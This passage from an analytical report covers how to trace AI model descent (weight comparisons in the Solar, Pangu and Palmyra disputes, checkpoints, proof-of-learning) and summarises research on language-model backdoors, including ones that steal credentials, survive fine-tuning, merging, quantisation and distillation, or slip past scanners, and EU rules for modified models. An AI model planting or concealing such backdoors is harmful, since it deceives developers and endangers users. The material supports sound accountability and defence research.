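The checkpoints were Kim's best evidence, because an early checkpoint can show whether a model started from another's weights even when the finished model can't. Ritch measured the distance between two versions of the open model Pythia that had started from identical random weights. On his scale, 0 means identical and about 1.57 means unrelated. The distance was 0.38 after 512 training steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, after 143,000. Long training can also obscure descent when the starting point was a finished model. In nine pairs where a developer had continued another model's pretraining, the median distance was 1.44. If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, its first checkpoints would have been much closer to GLM than the final model was.

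Ko apologised on 3 January, two days after making the accusation. He said he had gone public before checking his findings further because the model was a matter of national discussion. Kevin Ko, a researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, had also posted that Solar did not derive from GLM. One complaint had some substance, because Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase to help other people run Solar. Kim denied manipulating the licence, but the company changed its wording to cite the source accurately.

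Upstage kept its place in the competition and was one of three teams to reach the final stage in August 2026 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

### Pangu Pro MoE

Six months before the Solar dispute, a similar accusation against Huawei had ended without resolution. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which developers copy an ordinary model's feed-forward parts several times and continue the training. This produces a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts and uses only a few of them for any one token.

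HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compared how the spread of the attention weights changes from layer to layer. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of attention weight matrix, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also followed similar curves, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed substantially. As a check, HonestAGI looked at a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models, and found that it kept its parent's pattern.

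Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab added that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The choice of chips is irrelevant to the accusation, because a developer can load downloaded weights onto any suitable hardware.

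Bin Adil and Aamir recount that HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from the web and that the argument continued in the international press. They also say that no neutral party could rerun the numbers, which is too strong, because Huawei had published Pangu's weights and anyone with the storage and skill could have repeated the comparison. Outsiders could not, however, examine how Huawei had trained the model.

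Later work has made the figure of 0.927 much weaker evidence of derivation. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found independent pairs that scored as high as 0.956 on the same measure. Their pairs with a shared base all scored above 0.99, but this does not establish that Pangu is independent, because most of those pairs were ordinary fine-tunes. Huawei's documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, which could plausibly lower a true descendant's score to 0.927. The figure is therefore compatible with either account.

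Zhang and Goldstein report that in a later test on LeaFBench, the shared set of test models, HonestAGI's measure classified 99.6 per cent of cases correctly. This result is hard to apply to Pangu, because such measures need a threshold fitted to known cases, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that LeaFBench lacks some difficult kinds of descendant, such as pruned and enlarged models. In a separate comparison of 25 models, they listed Pangu's origin as unclear.

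A second weight test with different weaknesses would help most. Chen and colleagues found that the methods of Zeng and colleagues gave scores close to zero on the independent pairs that scored high on HonestAGI's measure. A clearly positive result for Pangu and Qwen from one of those methods would be much stronger evidence of derivation than HonestAGI's 0.927.

HonestAGI also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report. It wrote that the model's main contributors probably knew of the misconduct, though comparing weights cannot show what they knew.

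### Copied models and unnamed ones

Some older accusations were easier to confirm. In June 2024 outsiders showed that much of Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, was copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Part of the evidence was that Llama3-V could read oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Few developers would think to include these in training data, so the ability served as an unintended fingerprint. In September 2024 a developer promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. Bin Adil and Aamir observe that in these cases, as with Pangu, the investigation depended on somebody with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on it.

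Disputes of this kind seldom reach a court. An exception came in 2025, when the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against Yiruike. Both companies offered a filter that turns people into comic-book characters. The court found that Yiruike had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, and held that this was unfair competition. As in the American maize case, the claimant had to prove copying but did not need a rule about how much a derived product may differ from the original.

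Products that customers can reach only through a programming interface are harder to investigate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by how often they give each possible one-token answer to a set of questions. The American company Writer markets its model Palmyra X5 as developed in-house. On this test, Palmyra's distance from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two samples of the same model, 0.140. The finding is about what the service returned at the time and does not show that Writer meant to deceive anyone. The paper allows for innocent explanations.

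The paper's other matches are much less convincing. Models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi and InclusionAI also fell among the Qwen models, but so did a Llama model that the chip company Nvidia had heavily modified. At a distance of 0.303, it was closer to the Qwen models than to any Llama model. Its descent from Llama is documented, so a model's presence among the Qwen models is poor evidence that it came from one.

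Investigators rarely learn whether they were right, but in one case they did within days. On 20 August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. In an analysis dated 23 August, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) compared its settings with those of 422 other models, found that only Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line matched, and then checked the result with test texts. Three days later, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The audit had named the right family and version but had not tried to predict the variant, which had a new architecture. It therefore identified whose product Ox Alpha was, but did not show whether its weights came from an earlier GLM.

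### Which records can prove a history

Upstage could answer Ko within a day because it had kept records. Developers can keep several kinds, and a dishonest developer could get round each of them:

| Record | What it can show | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | How the model's errors fell during training | Write a false log afterwards |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A path from random weights to the finished ones | Construct false checkpoints |
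| Signed and dated file | Who vouched for an exact file, and when | Sign a copied model |
| Bill of materials | Which models, data and software the developer declares | Leave something out |
| Proof-of-learning | That training leads from one checkpoint to the next | Exploit the allowed margin of error |

A training log becomes useful when an investigator can check it against something else, such as the loss expected of an untrained model. An untrained model assigns about the same probability to every token, so with Solar's vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, its cross-entropy loss should start near the natural logarithm of 196,000, or 12.2. A model that began with another model's weights and tokenizer would start far lower. A model that began with another's weights but a new tokenizer, as in Zhang and Goldstein's work, could still start at 12.2, but its loss should then fall suspiciously fast for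 a model supposedly trained from scratch.

If the developer also has checkpoints, the investigator can run each one on some text and see whether its errors match the log. The weights should also follow a plausible path during training. For Pythia, Ritch found that the squared distance between a checkpoint and the finished model was almost exactly proportional to the amount of training remaining, weighted by step size. A forger would have to produce checkpoints that fit both the log and this pattern.

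Proof-of-learning goes further by having the developer record the data used between checkpoints. The investigator then repeats a few stretches of training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next, since repeating all of it would take as much computation as training the model did. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results will not match exactly. The investigator must allow a margin of error, and a forger can aim for checkpoints that fall just inside it.

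Most of these forgeries are easier after an accusation than before it. A developer can guard against suspicion of forgery by publishing a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint during training, as an owner can do with a planted fingerprint. In a dispute, the developer can then release the checkpoints, and anyone can confirm that they existed on the dates claimed. To cheat, the developer would have to start preparing a false history during training. Adding a digital signature identifies who signed the file and lets later users check whether anyone has altered it since. The signature doesn't show where the weights came from, because a thief can also sign a stolen model.

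A bill of materials lists a model's components, including any base model. Like the parent field on Hugging Face, it is only as reliable as the developer who wrote it. Ritch audited 101 of those parent labels and found that the weights contradicted two of them. In several other cases, the named parent was a near relative of the true one. For example, eight models whose labels gave Qwen3-1.7B as the parent were almost identical to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions. That error could matter a good deal to somebody tracing a fault, because the fault might have entered during instruction training, which these eight models never had.

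One of the two contradicted labels may be correct. It lists a Llama model with a billion weights as the parent of a model with half a billion, so the developer may have pruned the larger model to make the smaller one. Ritch's method also failed to connect Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, although Meta made the 1B model by pruning the 8B model and then distilling into the result. Zhang and Goldstein's test did connect that pair.

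In 2026, developers document the origins of their models far less than they could. Pythia's developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, but most companies release only the finished weights. Software for signing models and standard formats for bills of materials exist, but Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to use either. Proof-of-learning remains mainly a research idea.

### When should a developer have to open its records?

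In plant breeders' law, strong evidence of similarity can oblige the breeder of the newer variety to show how they bred it, mainly because only the breeder has the records. The same reason applies equally to AI developers. Even with better tests, Ko could not have proved from outside whether Upstage had trained Solar from scratch. Upstage could do so in a day, and its disclosure helped end the dispute much sooner than further argument about cosine similarity would have.

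One of two serious objections is that training records contain trade secrets, such as the data mixture, the settings, and failed experiments. The accuser may be a competitor who would like to see them. The seed industry lets a tribunal or a neutral expert examine confidential records without showing them to the other side, and that would work here too. Upstage chose a public session instead, perhaps because a private examination would have done little for its reputation three days before an evaluation.

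The other objection is that accusations cost almost nothing to make, which is more of a problem for models than for plants. A breeder who suspects a rival has to obtain the plants and pay a laboratory. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with one another would take about 17 hours of computing and cost $30, not counting download time. Those models form 499,500 pairs, so if the test wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a thousand, it could lead to about 500 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match, and it reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's.

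A similarity score should therefore create an obligation only if it lies well outside the range for unrelated models of the same kind, on a test that others can repeat. Ko's finding would have failed this standard immediately, because Phi scored as high as Solar. HonestAGI's would have passed in July 2025, when 0.927 seemed far above the baseline, but failed a year later, when Chen and colleagues published a better baseline. The accuser should not choose the baseline alone. Where both models' weights are public, as they were with Pangu, it is reasonable to ask for a second kind of weight test before asking for records.

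The case for disclosure is stronger when the weights are secret. Outsiders can't test Palmyra X5's weights, and its answers match Qwen's about as closely as two samples from one model match each other. Its developer, Writer, would not need to reveal how it trained the model. A neutral expert could compare the weights on Writer's servers with the Qwen weights Alibaba has published and report only whether they matched.

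The plant rule also relies on someone with the power to enforce it. A court or an arbitrator can decide against a breeder who refuses to produce records, but a developer accused on social media can refuse and the question stays open. Organisations that reward or rely on a claim of originality could partly take on this enforcing role. The Korean government, for instance, could have required all five teams to deposit hashes of their checkpoints when they entered, so that an accusation would lead to an examination by its own experts instead of a livestream.

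Any requirement to keep checkpoints has to be in place before training starts. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of Solar takes up 200 gigabytes, and 50 take up 10 terabytes. A large company can easily afford to store that much, but a small developer may have deleted its checkpoints to save money. Outsiders could not tell whether the developer no longer had the checkpoints or was withholding them to hide copying.

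## Experiments on backdoors that pass to derived models

Weight comparisons and training records can show that one model descends from another, but a descendant does not inherit all of its ancestor's traits. Anyone tracing a fault also has to find out whether it came with the weights. Backdoors are useful for studying this because researchers plant them, so they know what the backdoor is and can count how often it still works in the derived model.

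These experiments usually report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour. The false triggering rate is the share of ordinary prompts that produce it. If the first is 100 per cent and the second is zero, ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated the idea on image classifiers in *BadNets* (2017). In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models backdoors that made them write insecure code or repeat a hostile sentence. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove those backdoors, and that one made them harder to detect. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave much more varied results, so the *Sleeper Agents* result alone does not establish that a backdoor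 outlasts almost any further training.

### Fine-tuning and safety training

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted simple backdoors in three small language models while training them to classify opinions as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave models that write software a backdoor that made them try to send a file of passwords to an outsider. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of programming work.

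| Study and model | Success rate before | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% |

Fine-tuning weakened all six backdoors, but only one stopped working completely in the tests. Both studies also found that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive fine-tuning much better than these did. The backdoors in the table were not prepared in this way.

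A backdoor's success rate can partly recover after falling. Cui and colleagues planted another backdoor in the 1.5-billion-weight model, and its success rate fell from 100 to 4 per cent after the first round of fine-tuning, then rose to 17 per cent after a second round that added mathematics and programming. They also tried writing backdoors directly into the weights, without poisoned training data. These worked only 49 to 69 per cent of the time at first, but still worked 48 to 54 per cent of the time after the first round.

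In both studies, the clean data came from the same kind of task as the backdoor, which probably helped to remove it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that acquired its backdoor during training on programming data. A developer then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, and the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so the developer would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

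Zhan and colleagues next trained their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The success rates hardly moved, going from 8 to 7 per cent in the smallest model, staying at 20 per cent in the middle one and going from 7 to 8 per cent in the largest. This agrees with what *Sleeper Agents* found about reinforcement learning, but that older study's finding that supervised fine-tuning also failed now looks less general. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites work in which a newer form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activations, improved backdoor removal even when the defenders did not know the trigger.

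Whether a backdoor seems to have survived can depend on how it is tested. The rates in the table for the programming models come from 100 prompts per model, with the trigger at a random point in the work. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the first possible point, the backdoor worked in 2 of 100 tests on the fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model and in none on the smallest. Even with no successes in 100 tests, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

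The result for the largest model is also less realistic than the others. The model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks before the backdoor was planted and 6.7 per cent afterwards. A developer who downloaded it would probably have noticed that something was wrong without knowing the cause.

### Adapters, merges and compressed copies

A low-rank adapter can carry a backdoor by itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same backdoor in 12 copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, changing all the weights in some and training only an adapter in others. They recovered a working trigger from every copy. Adapters make a backdoor's source easier to trace because they leave the base weights unchanged, so an investigator can remove the adapter and test the base model alone. If the backdoor stops working, the base model did not contain it in working form.

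Merging can dilute a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones in equal shares, so the merged model received only a tenth of the weight changes that carried the backdoor. Simple backdoors tend to weaken when merged this way. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, treats merging as a defence for this reason.

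Dilution works less well on triggers that exploit a weakness in the shared base model, because every parent of the merge has inherited that weakness and averaging the parents does not remove it. As a defence, Pawlak and colleagues isolated the weight changes produced by a simple backdoor of their own and subtracted them from the merge, which reduced the effect of other, unknown backdoors. When a backdoor exploits a weakness in the base model, the fault lies partly with the contributor who planted it and partly with the base model, which an honest developer may have released without knowing about the weakness.

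A merged model can have a backdoor even if tests found none in its parents. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that developers check models both before and after merging.

Quantisation has mostly left backdoors working. When Pandey and Ye (2025) compressed backdoored image classifiers from 32 bits per weight in *Quantization Blindspots*, the backdoors still worked more than 99 per cent of the time at 8 bits and more than 90 per cent at 4 bits. Some of the edits that *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested in models that process both images and text stopped working after quantisation, but so did the models' ordinary functions. Quantisation may have undone Perplexity's attempt to remove refusals from R1, but it is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

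Pandey and Ye also reported that detection fell from 20 per cent at full precision to zero at 8 bits. They ran five detection methods on two sets of images, so the drop was from two detections in ten tests to none. More strikingly, eight of the ten tests missed the backdoor before any compression.

### Distillation

Whether a student acquires its teacher's backdoor depends heavily on what it learns from. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families to refuse requests containing a trigger. The teachers refused 98.5 to 100 per cent of these requests. Some students then learned from text the teachers had written, while others learned to match the teachers' probabilities for the next token. No student saw an example of the backdoor.

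The students that learned from text refused 1.7 per cent of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2 per cent for models with no such training. Those that learned from probabilities averaged 20.5 per cent, and one reached 85.5 per cent. A backdoored teacher writes normally when the trigger is absent, so its text contains little evidence of the backdoor. Its probabilities also contain information about other words it might have chosen. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap appeared in both families.

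Some of the students were smaller than their teachers and so could not have started from the same weights. One still refused 56.5 per cent of triggered prompts. A backdoor can therefore pass between models that share no inherited weights and would look unrelated in a weight comparison. But few companies let outsiders see full probabilities, so mainly developers who have the teacher's weights or work for the company that owns them could pass on a backdoor this way.

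### A backdoor that needs clean data

In the experiments described so far, the poisoned data or weights were enough to create the backdoor. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned data did almost nothing until they added clean data.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it did not. Extra training on the first 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and a copy trained on 20 times as many lists of that kind answered in German at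 most 4 per cent of the time.

The same thing happened with data that no teacher model had written. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give obsolete bird names to users with a particular name, and it then sometimes wrote like someone from the nineteenth century on other subjects. It did so in 8.1 per cent of its answers to those users when trained on the obsolete names alone, and in 71.9 per cent when the training also included examples with current bird names for other users. They also ran a test with examples of a model cheating on its tasks under a particular instruction. Adding examples without cheating raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed at about 4 per cent.

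Clarke and colleagues explain this by what training links German to. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either one. It tends to link German to the task, which does not appear in ordinary conversation, so nobody sees the effect. The clean lists show that the task does not go with German, so training links German to the name instead. A simple statistical model of this process predicts that the student will show about 3 per cent of the trait without the clean lists and 76 per cent with them. These figures are close to the results, but Clarke and colleagues chose the model's constants for illustration, so the match is not independent confirmation.

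Clean data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which the trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the data was clean. The model also produced no German when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. Their language experiments used two fairly small models and almost always trained adapters. When they trained all the weights of one model instead, the backdoor usually appeared and then faded as training continued.

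Suppose one supplier provides the poisoned lists, another provides the clean ones, and a developer trains a model on both. Removing either set would prevent the backdoor, so a test based only on whether the harm would have happened without a contribution would implicate both suppliers. But the poisoned lists determine the trigger and the behaviour, while any similar clean lists could have replaced the second supplier's. That supplier could not have found the problem by inspecting its own data or by training a model on it.

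A supplier that had unknowingly passed on the poisoned lists could also have trained a model on them and found nothing wrong. Only the developer had both sets and could test a model trained on them together. This is a good reason to expect developers to test the finished model as well as each dataset, but it does not excuse whoever poisoned the data.

The split could be even harder to assess if a base model were trained on one kind of data and its descendant on the other. Clarke and colleagues put both kinds into one training run, so their results do not show whether a base model trained on the poisoned data could seem harmless at release and develop the backdoor when somebody else fine-tuned it on clean data. If that can happen, a test of the base model at release would find no backdoor, even though the poisoned data was one of the backdoor's two causes.

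### How well scanners find backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model 510 times, with different settings, using only the marker that opens a user's turn. It collects strings that recur in the output and puts each in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger makes the answers more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the question. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

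The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21 per cent. All 41 backdoors produced the same hostile sentence, and the team had planted 39 of them itself, so the detection rate applies to one simple kind of backdoor. In a harder test, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Two rival scanners found fewer of the fixed-sentence backdoors in every model family on which they finished running.

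Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its backdoor scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the backdoor gives a fixed response. The scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, and may struggle when the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in fiction such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested the scanner's main assumption, but not the whole scanner.

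Other scanners have impressive results within narrow limits. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines the weights without running the model. Its method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 made by an attacker who had adapted to the method. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks adapters for image generators, raised no false alarms on 120 clean adapters for each kind of attack. The clean and backdoored adapters had the same training settings, so the scanner could not use the settings to tell them apart.

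When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it suggests a trigger, so anyone with the model can easily check the result by trying that trigger. A negative result is much weaker evidence, especially if the attacker knew how the scanner worked.

### What a shared backdoor shows about descent

Two models may respond to the same odd phrase in the same way because one came from the other, or because both developers trained on the same poisoned data. Training on the bird names in the study by Clarke and colleagues gave the same backdoor to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one of Google's Gemma models, which then wrote in the old-fashioned style 71.9 and 77.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the same backdoor to models from several unrelated families.

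This could happen by accident if poisoned pages are on the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning experiments in which the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. If that were also true of training from scratch, a few hundred pages would have little effect on a very large model.

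A planted fingerprint is better evidence of descent than an ordinary backdoor, because other developers are unlikely to have trained on its secret prompts by chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 models descend from a base model with a backdoor, and that the backdoor survives in 40 per cent of those descendants. Assume also that any model that lacks it has a 5 per cent chance of learning it from poisoned data, or 20 per cent if that data is common.

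| How the model came to have the backdoor | Poisoned data rare (5%) | Poisoned data common (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited it from the base model | 80 | 80 |
| Descended from the base, lost it and learned it again | 6 | 24 |
| Unrelated to the base and learned it from the data | 40 | 160 |

When poisoned data is rare, 86 of the 126 models with the backdoor descend from the base, so finding the backdoor in a model raises the chance of descent from 20 to 68 per cent. When poisoned data is common, a model with the backdoor has only a 39 per cent chance of descent. An investigator using a shared backdoor as evidence of descent needs to know how widely the poisoned data had spread, but this is often unknown.

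Descent from the base model is also an unreliable sign that a model has the backdoor. In the first case, 114 of the 200 descendants lost the backdoor and did not learn it again. A backdoor in the base model is a good reason to test every descendant, but it does not show that any particular one has it. The absence of the backdoor does not rule out descent either, since 114 of the 874 models without it (13 per cent) descend from the base.

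### Proving where a fault came from

In the mandarin case, the claimant lost although nobody disputed the fruit's ancestry, because the newer variety had not retained two traits of the older one. Somebody who blames a base model for a fault also has to prove descent and retention separately. A complete case has four parts:

1. The base model had the fault when its developer released it.
2. The later model descends from that version of the base model.
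3. The fault survived in the later model.
4. Nobody added the fault, or added it again, after the base model's release.

The first part is easiest when the developer has documented the fault. Gaperon-8B, for instance, has a harmless backdoor that its makers planted while training it from scratch. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Usually an investigator has to test the released file and use a dated hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since release. Pandey and Ye note that researchers have made backdoors that stay inactive until somebody compresses the model, so testing only the full-precision file may not be enough.

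Weight comparisons can help with the second part, but they must identify the right version. If a company released a clean model in March and a backdoored update in June, evidence that the derived model came from the March version would clear the company. The two versions may have very similar weights, so the investigator may also need the later developer's download records.

To prove the third part, the investigator should test the version that people used, with the trigger in several positions and enough prompts to detect a low rate. The scoring method also matters, because a search for exact wording can miss a fault that has survived. Mansurov and colleagues first searched their students' answers for the exact sentence that the teachers used to refuse, and every student scored zero. A language model judge then found refusals in different words, including in the student that refused 85.5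 per cent of triggered prompts.

The fourth part is often the hardest. In the example above, a weight comparison would remove the 40 unrelated models, leaving 86 descendants with the backdoor, of which 80 (93 per cent) inherited it. If poisoned data were common, that share would be only 77 per cent. The investigator can do better by testing every version between the base model and the faulty one. A backdoor that works in all of them probably came from the base. If it disappears in one version and returns in the next, somebody may have added it again, though Cui and colleagues saw a backdoor that had almost stopped working partly recover without new poisoned data.

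If the later developer still has its training data, the investigator can also repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy of the base model. If the backdoor appears, the later data is enough to explain it. If it does not, the original base model probably contributed something, although the findings of Clarke and colleagues leave open the possibility that neither the model nor the later data was enough alone.

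The comparison with the mandarins fails because different traits matter in the two cases. A backdoor adds nothing to a model's value and would never qualify as an essential characteristic, but it may be the only trait that matters to the person it harmed. A backdoor's survival is also weak evidence of how much of the original model remains. A fine-tune may lose the backdoor while keeping nearly all of its base model's abilities, and a merge containing a much smaller share of the same base may still have it.

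## Who answers for a fault inherited from a base model

Proving that a backdoor came from a base model does not by itself make anyone liable for the harm it caused. Plant breeders' law is of limited help because it gives the first breeder a right over later varieties, whereas accountability depends on who owes a duty to the people a later model harms. A breeder who proves that a rose is an essentially derived variety (EDV) gains a say in its sale, but does not have to compensate growers if the rose is prone to mildew.

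This difference also reverses what each side wants to prove. In a plant dispute, the earlier breeder argues for derivation and the later one against it. When a model causes harm, the later developer wants to show that the fault came from the base model, and the base model's maker has reason to deny it. One company might argue both ways, asserting descent to enforce its licence and disputing it when a customer complains of a backdoor. The later developer has a motive to open its records, but they cover only the fine-tuning. The base model's maker holds the original training data and has little reason to disclose it.

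EDV law follows a chain of varieties back to the first and can pass over the breeders in between, and someone tracing a backdoor may likewise have to look past a company that only compressed the model. But an EDV has a single initial variety, while a merged model can inherit faults from several parents, and the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues created with number lists needed both poisoned and clean data. A breeder's claim also ends when protection does, but a backdoor remains just as dangerous after the rights in the base model expire.

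### The EU's test for modified models

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its *provider*, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who modified it becomes the new model's provider.

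Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

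For many language models, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly:

*C = 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, so a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the threshold. Yet a set that size could easily contain enough poisoned examples to create a backdoor, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

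The formula measures the computation used to make a change, which can be a poor guide to the change's effects. Perplexity's retraining altered what R1 would discuss but used far less than a third of the computation of R1's original training. Quantisation requires no training, yet it apparently brought R1's refusals back. A chain of modifications can also avoid the threshold. If four developers in turn each add 30 per cent of the original computation, the final model has had more new training than old, but none of the four has become its provider.

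The Commission chose this criterion because developers can estimate computation fairly easily, and because a modifier who uses that much of it has probably added a large amount of data worth documenting. It also acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the criterion. But the estimates are loose, because providers may report any figure they believe to be accurate within 30 per cent. A modification that used 40 per cent of the original computation could be reported as using 31 per cent.

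A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. In the example, the threshold would fall to about a seventh of what it was, or some 700 billion tokens. A company that keeps its base model's training figures secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

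The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat someone who makes a small but drastic change as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that look less likely, because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. Those who become providers generally have to document only their own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

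Who modified a model can be unclear. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original company's online service, the company keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may determine whether the customer or the company is the modifier.

### Changes to the AI Act in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the obligations for general-purpose models still apply, and none of the 11 changes it lists affects when a modifier becomes a provider. However, the list omits a change to Article 25 that is directly relevant to inherited faults.

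Article 25 deals with complete AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, rather than models alone. If another company turns a system into a high-risk one, that company becomes its provider. The original provider must now tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. This would help with a weakness the original provider had discovered, but not with a backdoor it had missed. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

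The EU's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for AI models on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and opened a channel for companies that build on models to report problems. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Many base models in use today are that old, so their makers may not yet have to supply the documentation that would help others trace a fault.

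### Liability for defective software

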